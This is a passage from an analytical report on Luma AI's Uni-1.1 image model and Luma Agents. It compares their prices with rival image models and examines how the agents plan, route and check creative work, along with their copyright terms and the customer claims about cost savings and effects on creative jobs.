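| Nano Banana Pro | 1099 | 1100 | $134.00 |
| grok-imagine-image (xAI) | 1069 | 1020 | $20.00 |
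| Uni-1.1 Max | 1068 | 1014 | $100.00 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite (ByteDance) | 1057 | 1009 | $35.00 |
| Uni-1.1 | 1039 | 993 | $40.40 |

The claim mostly holds for the standard version compared with Google's models. Uni-1.1 costs 30% as much as Nano Banana Pro and 60% as much as Nano Banana 2. At 2,048 pixels, Nano Banana 2 costs $0.101, and Uni-1.1 costs 40% as much.

Uni-1.1's price advantage over OpenAI's GPT Image 2 depends on the quality setting. At its high setting, GPT Image 2 costs about five times as much as Uni-1.1. At its medium setting, Arena gave a median cost of $0.06 per edit in November, compared with $0.0434 for Uni-1.1. GPT Image 2 still ranked 5th of 64 at that setting.

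The claim that Uni-1.1 is less than half the price of comparable models fails if "comparable" means equally popular with voters. In Artificial Analysis' editing list, six models are within four points of Uni-1.1. Four of them cost between $26 and $40 per thousand images, slightly less than Uni-1.1, and the other two cost $75 and $80, slightly less than twice as much as Uni-1.1. Uni-1.1 does produce larger images than the 1,024 pixels on which Artificial Analysis bases its prices, which is useful to buyers who need the detail.

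Cheaper and better-liked models already existed when Luma made the claim. xAI had released grok-imagine-image in January, and ByteDance had released Seedream 5.0 Lite in February. In May, The Decoder described Luma's prices as in line with Google's and OpenAI's, which is accurate for Max but overstates the standard version's price. At $0.10, Max costs about the same as Nano Banana 2 at 2,048 pixels, and voters like it less.

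Luma has faced much stronger competition since May. In September, 19 models ranked above Uni-1.1 Max in editing, and 12 of them cost less. Meta's Muse Image cost a tenth as much. In Arena's November figures, the median cost of an edit was $0.05 for the top model, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, and $0.03 for the fourth, MAI-Image-2.7. Artificial Analysis gives a far higher price for Sunburst because it tested the "max" setting. Arena has too little cost data to include Uni-1.1 Max, but Luma charges $0.103 for an edit with it, about twice Sunburst's median.

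Companies that need guaranteed capacity pay more. Luma rents it in units of one Uni-1.1 request per minute, with a minimum of eight units. On a one-month contract each unit costs $3,800, so the smallest order is $30,400 a month. Luma puts the effective price at $0.088 per image, or $0.049 on a one-year contract, but these figures assume the customer uses its full capacity around the clock. A studio that generates images a third of the time would pay about $0.26 per image on the one-month contract.

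Luma also argues that Uni-1.1 saves money because customers need fewer attempts. The reasoning is sound, since the cost of a usable picture is the price per picture divided by the share that are usable. At 2,048 pixels, Uni-1.1 is cheaper than Nano Banana 2 as long as it needs fewer than two and a half times as many attempts. But Luma has published no success rates.

Dividing each model's price per edit by the share of English tasks it solved in the October reasoning test gives a rough cost per correct edit on difficult tasks. For Uni-1.1, that cost was about $0.10 if the researchers tested the standard version and about $0.23 if they tested Max, compared with $0.20 for Nano Banana 2 at 2,048 pixels.

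## How do Luma Agents carry out a creative project?

Luma Agents plan a project in text, send each job to one of Luma's models or another company's, and check and revise the results. People choose the direction and approve the finished work. Uni-1 makes some of the pictures, and Luma presents it as the foundation of the whole system. But the company has not disclosed which model does the planning or how the agents evaluate video and sound.

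### From a lipstick photo to a campaign

Jain demonstrated the agents to TechCrunch in March with a 200-word brief and a photo of a lipstick. The system produced ideas for an advertising campaign, including locations, fashion models and colour schemes. Luma's guides describe the stages that would follow these initial ideas.

A user would probably begin in Brainstorm Mode, where the agent writes text but doesn't generate images, video or sound. *The Luma Agent* (Barona, 2026) lists campaign strategies, visual styles and shot lists among the possible results. For the lipstick, the agent might propose a rooftop at dusk, a tiled bathroom and a night train, each with its own cast and palette. According to Luma's *Creative agents for creative professionals*, the agent can also search the web and extract information from PDFs, so it could work from the brand's guidelines. *Outcome-First Workflow*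 (Barona, 2026) recommends planning in this mode because it is cheaper, and suggests asking the agent which materials it needs before it starts. For this campaign, the materials might include the logo, the exact shade and photos of the tube from other angles.

In Create Mode, the agent picks a model for each job and writes the detailed prompt. It might send a still of the lipstick on marble to Uni-1 or Google's Nano Banana Pro, a clip of the tube opening to Luma's Ray3.14 or Google's Veo 3, and the voice-over to ElevenLabs. Users can also choose a model themselves. Luma has not explained how the agent chooses.

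The agent can develop several directions at once, so the rooftop, the bathroom and the train could appear side by side. Luma AI advertises ten directions before a morning meeting and fifty variants by the end of the day. At Luma's figure of 31 seconds per image, Uni-1 would need about 26 minutes to make fifty pictures in sequence, and less in parallel. Comparing the pictures might well take the team longer than generating them.

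The agent then compares its results with the brief and tries again if it finds a fault. The user can also reject a picture in the chat, and Barona suggests giving specific reasons and inviting the agent to ask questions before it changes anything. Once the team has settled on the rooftop, the agent can animate the still, add a voice, music and captions, reframe the film for different platforms and match a speaker's lips to other languages. Luma offers a practice board, Product to Campaign, that follows much the same steps to turn a single product image into localized advertising.

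Luma AI promises business customers a required human review before anything goes public. Whether the agent seeks approval earlier seems to depend on the user. Barona provides a prompt that asks the agent to split the work into small steps and wait for approval after each one. The agent in Google's rival creative tool, Flow, asks for permission by default before it spends credits, but users can turn this off.

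### What persistent context means

Luma uses the term "persistent context" for the agent's ability to keep a project's materials and decisions available from brief to delivery. Much of that context sits on a board, a zoomable workspace that the whole team can open. The lipstick board would hold the original photo, the generated versions and any notes or arrows people added. Users can find an item by describing it, for example as "the neon city video with rain". According to Barona, the agent also keeps a record of Brainstorm sessions and uses it when generating media later. If the team had already ruled out the night train, nobody should have to repeat that when work on the film begins.

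Outside models such as Veo receive only the prompt and pictures that the agent sends with each request, not this memory, so the agent has to include the right details every time. If it leaves out the reference photo, the film may show a different lipstick.

Luma's Master Reference Assets feature lets the user mark a character, product or logo that must stay the same, and the agent applies it to new variations, videos and translations. Consistency depends partly on how carefully the user does this. Barona writes that the agent maintains consistency "when anchored properly", and Luma advises users to define clearly what must not change.

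The memory also seems to be limited to one board. Barona describes it as extending "across the project board", and a user on Product Hunt, a site for discussing new products, asked for a way to save brand details instead of loading them for every job.

### How the agent checks its work

A coding agent writes a program, tests it, reads the error messages and changes the code until the tests pass. Jain wants creative agents to work the same way. VentureBeat quotes Jain's advice to "evaluate your work, fix it, and do that loop" until the result is accurate.

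For a picture of the lipstick, the loop might run like this:

1. The agent generates the rooftop scene from the brief and the product photo.
2. It compares the result with both and finds that the cap is silver, although the photo shows a gold one.
3. It requests an edit that changes only the cap.
4. It checks the new picture, including the parts that should have stayed the same, and either stops or tries again.

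The comparison with coding works best for faults that have a clear answer, such as a misspelled brand name or the wrong picture format. It works less well for taste, because no equivalent of a software test can establish whether a rooftop looks expensive enough for the brand. The agent has to estimate this, and further rounds may bring the picture closer to that estimate without bringing it closer to what the client wants.

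Using one model to both draw and check is also risky, because if Uni-1 misinterprets an instruction when it makes a picture, it may misinterpret it in the same way when it checks the picture. A separate model might catch the error. In the October reasoning tests, a separate verifier raised one agent's score, although the verifier model also did much of the grading.

VentureBeat credits the loop to Uni-1, reasoning that a model which both interprets and generates images can compare its output with the instruction. Luma's launch statement instead lists evaluation as an ability of Luma Agents, which it describes as "built on top of" the unified architecture. Some of the checking probably involves other models. Luma documents only text and still images as Uni-1's inputs, so it could check frames from a video but not the audio of a voice-over. Luma says the agent can analyse videos and transcribe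 speech, and its price list includes a separate transcription model, Whisper v3.

Luma has not published how often the loop finds a fault, how often it fixes one, or how many rounds it allows. Luma's *Terms of Service* (2026) also prohibit customers on ordinary plans from publishing "benchmarks or performance information" about the service. Luma warns that the agent can misunderstand instructions and make wrong assumptions, and recommends reviewing the results carefully.

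### A unified model in a chained product

Luma Agents would make most of the lipstick campaign with the kind of chained arrangement that Luma criticizes. The table shows some of the models available to the agents at launch and, according to Luma's *Plans & Pricing* page, in late November.

| Output | Luma's own models | Outside models at launch | Outside models in late November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
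| Still pictures | Uni-1, later Uni-1.1 | Nano Banana Pro, Seedream, GPT Image 1.5 | Nano Banana 2.1, Seedream 5.0, GPT-Image-2.5, Ideogram 4.5 |
| Video | Ray3.14, later also Ray3.2 | Veo 3, Sora 2, Kling 2.6 | Veo 3.1, Kling 4.0, Seedance 2.5, Flux 3 |
| Voice, music and sound effects | None | ElevenLabs | ElevenLabs, Seed Audio 1.0 |

Uni-1.1 was one of 14 image generators on the November list. It appears to have been one of several options from the beginning. *The New Luma Agents* (Barona, 2026), dated six days before the launch, listed an image model called Luma Omni beside Nano Banana, Seedream and GPT Image. A later version lists Uni-1 in its place, so Luma Omni was probably an earlier name for Uni-1.

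Luma's description of the product has also moved closer to what the company objected to in March. On its product page, Luma now promises to combine "specialized multimodal models into one continuous workflow". It nevertheless says on its home page that its speed "doesn't come from a wrapper", meaning a product that mainly adds an interface to other companies' models. That is fair for pictures from Uni-1 and video from Ray, but not true of the voice-over, for which Luma has no model of its own.

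Some press coverage did not distinguish between the model and the product. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, wrote that context is preserved "because there is no handoff between systems", but the same article listed models from six companies among which the agents divide their work.

Luma has continued to make this argument. In *Model chaining slowed AI down. Unified intelligence is how it accelerates*, an opinion piece published on the technology site TechRadar on 26 November, Day (2026) presents unified systems as a way to reduce complexity and speed up work. Day is Luma's head of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so the piece represents the company's position and is not independent support for it.

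Luma's case for unified reasoning can still hold even though its agents use many outside models. The planner has to instruct those models and evaluate their output. It may do both better if it has learned to make pictures, not only describe them, because it could predict how a scene will look. A single planner would also track the whole project, while each model in a simple pipeline receives only the previous model's output. On this reading, the agents need unified reasoning for planning but can leave much of the rendering to specialist models.

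But Luma has published no evidence for this claim about planning. A fair test would run the same agent with two different planners, Uni-1 and a capable general model, and compare the finished campaigns. The nearest evidence comes from the reasoning tests, where a chain with a strong separate planner did nearly as well as Uni-1.

Routing is easier to justify. Uni-1 alone could produce only the stills for the lipstick campaign. Routing also lets an agent adopt new models and replace withdrawn ones. Kling went from version 2.6 to 4.0 between the launch and October, and Sora 2 had disappeared from Luma's price list by late November.

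Routing can also save money, even at Luma's own prices. A Uni-1.1 picture costs 30 credits in the app, while a 2K picture from GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, the model at the top of Arena's November editing list, costs 10 credits at medium quality and 39 at high quality. This gives Luma a possible conflict of interest when its agent chooses between Luma's models and competitors' models. It is unknown whether the agent favours Luma's.

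Luma also supplies models for other companies' products. Adobe was its first launch partner for Ray3, and Krea, an early customer for Uni-1.1, is now developing a rival to Luma Agents. So Luma earns money from chained systems both by building its own and by supplying models for those that other companies build.

### Skills and other additions

In June, Luma (2026) introduced Skills, saved workflows that an agent can repeat with new material. A Skill combines the user's input, the models and tools it needs, and plain-language instructions. A cosmetics brand could use one to place each new lipstick shade in the same rooftop scene, with the same light and camera angle.

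A user can make a Skill by writing the instructions, describing the desired result in the chat, or selecting a finished picture and asking the agent to work backwards from it. Luma (2026) explains in a guide to the feature that a picture can carry a record of the input file, model, resolution and exact prompt used to make it. The agent then asks what Luma calls locking questions to settle what must stay fixed and what may change. For the lipstick, the shape of the tube would stay fixed and the shade would change.

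Luma recommends testing a Skill before saving it and explaining in its instructions how to handle edge cases. In Luma's example, a Skill adds smiles to the people in a photo. Its instructions should cover what to do when a person's face is hidden and whether dogs and cartoon characters should smile too.

Users can start a Skill from a menu or with a typed command, or let the agent choose one. The agent chooses based on each Skill's description, so a vague description could lead it to the wrong workflow. Users can also share a Skill through a link. Luma reminds recipients to install it only if they trust its creator, which is sensible because their agent will follow the creator's instructions.

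Luma's promise of the same level of quality every time is too strong, because image models' results vary between attempts and a Skill can depend on a model only while Luma still offers it. Runway, another AI video company, offers developers a more rigid alternative. *Product Campaign Image* describes a fixed recipe that turns one product picture and a style brief into four fashion campaign images. Developers can keep using a dated version of the recipe so that later updates do not change how it works. Luma's Skills cover a far wider range of tasks.

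Luma has also published guides to Connectors (June), a layers editor (July), the storyboard tool Scenes (August) and integrations with the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT (October). If users direct a campaign from one of those chatbots, another company's model may do some of the planning too.

Krea's planned product, Krea Bots, by contrast, has a separate agent for each craft. An agent called North acts as creative director, planning the job and briefing the others, which include an image maker, a video editor and a sound designer. Krea is still taking names for a waiting list. This design makes it clear which agent did what, and users can give each one lasting instructions. It also involves more handoffs, which by Luma's reasoning should make it worse, but no one has published a comparison.

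### Plans and limits

Luma sells three individual plans, all with a discount for annual payment.

| Plan | Monthly price | Monthly credits | Cost per 1,000 credits | Agent usage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plus | $30 | 10,000 | $3.00 | Basic allowance |
| Pro | $90 | 40,000 | $2.25 | 4 times Plus |
| Ultra | $300 | 150,000 | $2.00 | 15 times Plus |

Luma does not specify how much work the basic agent allowance covers. Larger customers negotiate a price for Team and Enterprise plans.

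A small version of the lipstick campaign would fit easily into the Plus plan. It might need:

- 50 pictures from Uni-1.1, at 30 credits each: 1,500 credits;
- three five-second clips from Ray3.2, made from stills at 1080p: 1,200 credits;
- voice-overs in five languages, 1,000 characters in all: 21 credits;
- one minute of music: 98 credits.

The total is 2,819 credits, or about $8.46 on the Plus plan. Video is the expensive part, since one five-second clip costs as much as 13 pictures. If each clip took three attempts, the total would rise to 5,219 credits, more than half the monthly allowance. High-dynamic-range video, which keeps more detail in bright and dark areas, costs twice as much as standard video.

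Unused credits expire at the end of the month. Luma returns the credits for failed generations, but a picture that doesn't match the brief probably doesn't count as a failure. Customers who run out of credits can set a limit on extra spending, and Luma stops charging when they reach it.

At Plus rates, a Uni-1.1 image costs nine cents in the app, about twice as much as through the API, so the app is poor value for anyone who needs only images.

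### Ownership, review and copyright

Luma's launch statement lists four legal safeguards for business customers: full ownership of their intellectual property, automated review to reduce copyright risk, records of human involvement, and a required human review before release. PPC Land notes that these records and reviews are most important to large companies and regulated industries, where proof of a human decision can matter legally or contractually.

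Customers get less than full ownership of the output. Under Luma's standard terms, the company transfers its own rights in the output to the customer "to the greatest extent permitted by Law", but if no copyright exists in the output, Luma has none to transfer. Customers may use the output commercially only if they made it under a paid plan that allows commercial use.

The use of outside models falls under their providers' terms, and Luma disclaims all liability for them. The lipstick campaign could therefore involve Luma's terms for the stills, Google's for the film and ElevenLabs' for the voice. Luma also limits what customers can recover from it. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarizes companies' terms, the maximum is $50 or six months of fees.

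Under the standard terms, Luma may also use a paying customer's inputs and outputs to train its models. It does not treat inputs as confidential, which could be a problem for an advertiser working on an unreleased lipstick. Customers must publicly disclose that a picture is AI-generated if it "identifies or resembles a person", which could be read to cover an invented fashion model.

Enterprise customers have separate terms. Luma's *The world’s most intelligent creative agent for enterprise* promises that nothing they create will be used for training, and offers them access controls and help from Luma's creative staff.

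The automated review is meant to catch images that are too close to someone else's work. Luma has not explained what the system compares images with or how often it misses a match. The launch statement also doesn't mention indemnification, a promise to cover a customer's legal costs if someone sues over an image. Adobe offers some business customers indemnification for the output of its own Firefly models. It puts other companies' models under separate terms, much as Luma does.

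Records of human involvement matter because US copyright law requires a human author. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), AI output can be copyrighted only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements. This can happen if a person's own work remains visible in the output, or if they creatively arrange or modify it. Prompts alone are not enough because, with current technology, they give users too little control over the output, according to the Office's explanation quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025).

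Writing many prompts does not help either. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* says the Copyright Office compared repeated prompting to the "sweat of the brow" argument, which bases copyright on effort. The Supreme Court had already rejected that argument in *Feist*.

The value of the lipstick campaign's records would depend on what people did. A log of sixty prompts would document a lot of work but would probably not establish authorship of the picture. A human photographer's shot of the lipstick could have its own copyright protection, which could cover the parts still visible in the advertisement. Evidence that an editor chose and arranged the clips, or that a retoucher repainted the lips, would also help.

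Copyright could protect the final film as a whole even if it does not protect some of its parts. The TMCA, a legal site, quotes the Office's example of a film that can have copyright although its AI-generated special effects or backgrounds alone cannot. The Office decides such questions case by case.

Luma has not described what its records contain. The details attached to a generated picture would mostly document prompts and model settings, so to support a copyright claim, the records would also need to include the changes people made by hand. The required review before release is unlikely to provide this evidence. A reviewer can catch the wrong shade or a misleading claim, but approving a finished picture is different from determining its expressive elements. Without copyright, the brand might be unable to stop a competitor from copying the rooftop picture.

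## What results have advertisers and studios had?

Luma's customers report large time savings, and at least one has produced a finished commercial. Nearly all the figures come from Luma, its customers or its business partners, and nobody has compared the results with similar work made without AI. The best-known figures are for a $15 million campaign turned into ads for under $20,000, but the two amounts probably cover different kinds of work. Research on online advertising suggests that AI-made ads attract about as many clicks as other ads, so advertisers would gain mostly from lower costs and faster production.

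### Who uses Luma's products

According to VentureBeat, Jain told TechCrunch in March that Luma had begun rolling out its agents with five organizations. Their involvement varies considerably.

| Organization | Status | What the evidence covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serviceplan Group | Signed partnership | The whole agency group, with offices in 24 countries |
| Publicis Groupe | Signed partnership | The Middle East and North Africa |
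| Mazda | Published work | One commercial for South Africa |
| Adidas | Named by Jain | No announced agreement or published work |
| Humain | Investor and business partner | Arabic-language models for Humain's own platform |

The Publicis agreement is narrower than Luma's launch publicity implied. In March, Luma AI wrote that Publicis Groupe was deploying the agents in strategy, creative development and production. But the partnership Luma (2026) had announced on 11 February was with Publicis Groupe Middle East. It made Luma the "preferred" supplier of generative AI there, which leaves room for others, and the announcement included no example of a campaign.

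Serviceplan made a broader commitment. Serviceplan Group (2026) announced on 19 February that it would use Luma's technology from strategy to delivery and that Luma would train its staff. In September, Luma's *How Serviceplan Cut Concept Time From 2 Months to 3 Days* (2026) reported that more than 6,500 people had been trained. Serviceplan's entire workforce is that size and includes data scientists and salespeople, so fewer people probably use Luma regularly.

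Luma AI's home page lists the other four companies as customers, along with the advertising group Dentsu, but not Adidas, which may only have run a trial. Humain is also a major Luma investor, so it is not an independent customer.

### The $15 million campaign

VentureBeat repeats Jain's account that Luma Agents turned what would have been a "$15 million, year-long ad campaign" into localized ads for several countries in 40 hours, for less than $20,000. He says the ads passed the brand's internal quality controls. If the two sums covered the same work, the cost would have fallen by a factor of more than 750.

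Jain's numbers have varied. In an article about the same launch posted by Infinity Compliance, Jain said two artists spent 40 hours on a campaign that would otherwise have taken 12 to 13 months and cost $12 million. This is probably the same project, since the 40 hours match. The $3 million difference suggests that the larger sum is a rough estimate, not a figure from anyone's accounts.

Neither article names the brand or explains what the $15 million would have paid for. The agents may have adapted an expensive existing campaign for other countries. They would then have started with an idea, a cast and a visual style, which are much cheaper to adapt than to create, with or without AI. Or the $15 million may be a guess at the cost of a campaign that never existed. That guess could include advertising space or a celebrity's fee, which AI does not make cheaper.

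The $20,000 is also hard to interpret because Jain did not specify whether it covered the people who wrote the brief, translated the ads or checked them. At Luma's Ultra plan rates, it would buy about 25,000 five-second video clips, far more than a set of ads needs, so most of the money probably went on something else. If it paid for two artists working 40 hours each, the rate would be up to $250 an hour, which is plausible for an agency's fee.

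Jain also gave no sales or other performance figures for the ads. Passing a brand's quality controls shows only that the brand found them acceptable.

PPC Land's *Luma launches AI agents that handle full creative projects end to end* (2026) cites a more ordinary estimate from research on AI-assisted commercials, in which production time fell from weeks to about ten days and costs fell by up to 60%. With a 60% saving, a $15 million campaign would still cost $6 million.

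### Mazda's commercial

Mazda's commercial is better evidence because the agency, the client and the film are all public. Luma (2026) announced in April that Boundless, an independent agency in Johannesburg, had used Luma Agents to make the film for the MX-5 sports car's return to South Africa. The camera stays in one place while drivers from the late 1980s to the present pass through the shot, each in the MX-5 of their time.

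Boundless took a Mazda commercial from brief to final approval in less than two weeks. It filmed real reference material, then used Luma to extend it and assemble the commercial. Luma's *How Boundless Made Mazda's First AI-Produced Commercial in Under Two Weeks* (2026) adds that people in London, Johannesburg and Brazil shared one board, where Mazda could approve the work as it developed. Some of the time saved may have come from quicker approvals rather than faster image-making.

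Luma advertises a "production cost avoided" of more than $1.2 million. The figure comes from Roanna Williams, a co-founder of Boundless, who estimated that filming 50 scenes of the car through the ages would have cost over 20 million rand. That is the full price of a conventional production. The saving would be that price minus what Boundless spent on its own filming, staff and software, which Luma has not published.

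Boundless probably would not have made the expensive version. Luma says an independent agency with a limited budget would normally have to choose a smaller idea. So Mazda seems to have benefited by getting a more ambitious film than it could otherwise have afforded, not by saving a million dollars.

Deolinda Da Costa, head of marketing at Mazda Southern Africa, said the project had allowed the company "to think more creatively and flexibly", but gave no figures for cost or car sales. Luma reports that Mazda has since made a longer-term agreement with Boundless for more AI-based work. That is better evidence of Mazda's satisfaction than a press release quotation, though Boundless also has an agreement with Luma and so has a reason to promote the result.

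### Faster pitches at Serviceplan

Serviceplan's savings come at an earlier stage, when an agency shows a client what an idea might look like. Alexander Schill, the group's creative chief, says this used to take about two months and €50,000, and that a nearly finished version now takes about three days. Luma does not give the new cost. A creative director at Serviceplan MAKE, one of the group's agencies, told Luma (2026) that studio work which once took several days now takes one.

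These claims are easier to believe than the $15 million story. A picture for a pitch only has to convey the idea, so a wrong detail on the product matters less than it would in a published advertisement. Image generation also removes the steps that made the old method slow, which were booking a studio, obtaining physical products and retouching the photographs.

Advertisers may not receive much of the saving, because an agency that needs fewer hours but charges the same price keeps the difference. Schill argues that agencies can no longer charge by the hour when the work takes so much less time, and should charge for the quality of the idea. In its February announcement, Serviceplan also presented AI as a way to protect profits while the industry's margins are under pressure.

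### Innovative Dreams and *Moses*

Luma's largest film project is with Innovative Dreams, a production services company in Manhattan Beach, California. Luma (2026) and the entertainment company Wonder Project announced it on 16 April, with backing from Amazon Web Services, which also invests in Luma. The director Jon Erwin founded and runs Innovative Dreams, which belongs to Wonder Project's studio division. Luma helps develop the company's tools.

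Its first production was *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-part series with Ben Kingsley for Amazon's Prime Video. The actors performed in front of a large LED wall, as in *The Mandalorian*. Digital backgrounds for such productions normally take months to prepare. Here, artists using AI could make and change them during the shoot, and editors could show the cast nearly finished scenes.

The Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs* (2026) describes how this worked. For the parting of the Red Sea, the team wrote text prompts for models from Luma and the Chinese company Kling and tried 18 versions. This took less than an hour instead of weeks, and Kingsley could then react to a tidal wave on the screen. For the Egyptian palace, the crew built columns from cardboard boxes and used AI to cover them with carvings. AI also made Kingsley look younger in some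 scenes, but Erwin did not let it generate the performance.

Erwin prepared the series in three weeks and shot it in one, according to TheWrap's *Hollywood's AI Appetite Has Sped Up* (2026). The Miami Herald reports Erwin's estimate that preparation alone would previously have taken six months. Even if that estimate is too high, the time saved is large.

The financial saving is less certain. Erwin says that such productions can be three to five times faster "at less than 30% the cost", but he has not disclosed the budget of *Moses*. The closest figures are for the second season of *House of David*, Erwin's earlier series, which used some 30 AI and traditional tools. Jeff Thomas, who directed two of its episodes, said each episode cost less than $5 million, while studios had expected $12 million to $15 million. A cost of $5 million would be 33% to 42% of the expected budget, which is again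 an estimate for a version nobody made.

*Moses* also provides little evidence about Uni-1. The Miami Herald credits Luma's models with part of the Red Sea scene without naming them, and moving water would have required a video model. It is also unclear how much of the saving came from each of Luma, Kling and filming everything on one stage.

Religion Unplugged's review, *‘The Old Stories: Moses’ Offers Up A Biblical Epic With An Artificial Soul*, accepts the religious case for the series' use of AI but criticizes the execution.

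### Do AI-made ads sell more?

The agency Aperture uses Uni-1 for images and Ray for video. Luma's *How Aperture Drove a 75% CPA Drop and 9x Scale* (2026) reports that cost per acquisition (CPA), the advertising cost of winning one customer, fell by more than 75% for one unnamed Aperture client. The client also raised its advertising budget ninefold.

Together, the two figures imply that the number of new customers, which is the budget divided by the CPA, rose by a factor of at least 9 / 0.25 = 36. A young company with a tiny initial budget could achieve this, but a large advertiser could not learn much from the result.

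The fall in CPA can be broken down further. If an advertiser pays for each time its ad appears, then

CPA = price per appearance / (click rate × purchase rate)

Suppose showing an ad 1,000 times costs $10, 1% of viewers click, and 2% of those who click buy something. The advertiser gets 10 clicks and, on average, 0.2 customers, so each customer costs $50. The two rates multiplied together would have to quadruple to cut this to $12.50 at the same ad price.

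Better pictures could have contributed to the fall, but so could Aperture's other changes. Its software also suggests new ads based on which earlier ones worked, and a strategist approves each suggestion. Luma describes no control group, such as similar customers who saw conventionally made ads over the same period, so a better offer or a busier season could also explain part of the fall. Luma is also inconsistent about what the 75% measures, since its overview page, *Case Studies*, presents it as a reduction in production cost.

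Independent evidence points to a much smaller effect. PPC Land summarizes research from early 2026 on Taboola, a company that places ads on publishers' websites. AI-made ads had click rates at least as high as those of human-made ads, and did not reduce the share of people who went on to buy or sign up. They did particularly well for food and drink and for personal finance. They matched human-made ads only if they did not look obviously AI-generated.

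This research did not involve Luma's products, and PPC Land does not report how many ads the researchers compared or how they matched them. Taboola's network reaches about 600 million people a day, but that figure is not the sample size. The comparison could be misleading if, for example, more experienced advertisers were quicker to use AI. The condition about appearance may also reflect overall quality, because ads that don't look artificial may be the better-made ones.

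Still, the finding is consistent with a modest version of Luma's case. If an AI-made ad works as well as a conventional one and costs less, the advertiser benefits even if sales don't rise. But the finding gives no reason to expect a fourfold improvement like Aperture's.

### Effects on creative jobs

Luma responds to worries about jobs by saying that agents coordinate the tools so that people can "focus on taste, direction, and strategy", as Jain put it in the launch statement. Some customers agree. The creative director at Serviceplan MAKE says the team now spends longer questioning its ideas because it knows it can visualize them quickly. Schill reports that Serviceplan has used the extra capacity to take on more work and has not cut staff.

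Both are managers at a company that has committed heavily to Luma, and an agency's own staff numbers can leave out much of the effect on jobs. The studio shoots and retouching that Serviceplan MAKE now skips may have employed freelancers and outside firms. Aperture wanted to make more ads without hiring people or relying on "costly external vendors". Photographers and retouchers can lose work this way even if no agency dismisses anyone.

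The effect is easier to see in film. The palace set for *Moses* had room for only 20 extras, and AI supplied hundreds more. When the Miami Herald's reporter asked about the extras this displaced, Erwin replied that the series "would have never been made otherwise". That may well be true, but then the low cost of *Moses* saved no one money. AI saved money only if a studio would otherwise have paid for a conventional version, and in that case the extras did lose work.

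Erwin argues more broadly that cheaper productions will lead studios to make more of them and therefore employ more people overall. This is possible, but it requires a lot of growth. If each production cost 30% as much, studios would have to make about 3.3 times as many just to spend the same amount, and some of that money would go to computing instead of wages.

AI could bring some production back to Los Angeles while eliminating jobs in India and other countries with lower wages, where Hollywood has long sent laborious visual-effects work. Entertainment employment in Los Angeles has fallen by 30% from its 2022 peak. Erwin told an AI conference that *Moses* employs 600 people there, compared with a crew of 100 at the shoot. The larger number may include editors, AI artists and others who worked before or after filming.

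Many people in the industry remain hostile to AI. At the same conference, Amazon MGM Studios announced that the animator Jorge R. Gutierrez would join its fund for AI-assisted projects. Gutierrez withdrew two days later after widespread criticism, and apologized to those upset by his decision to join.
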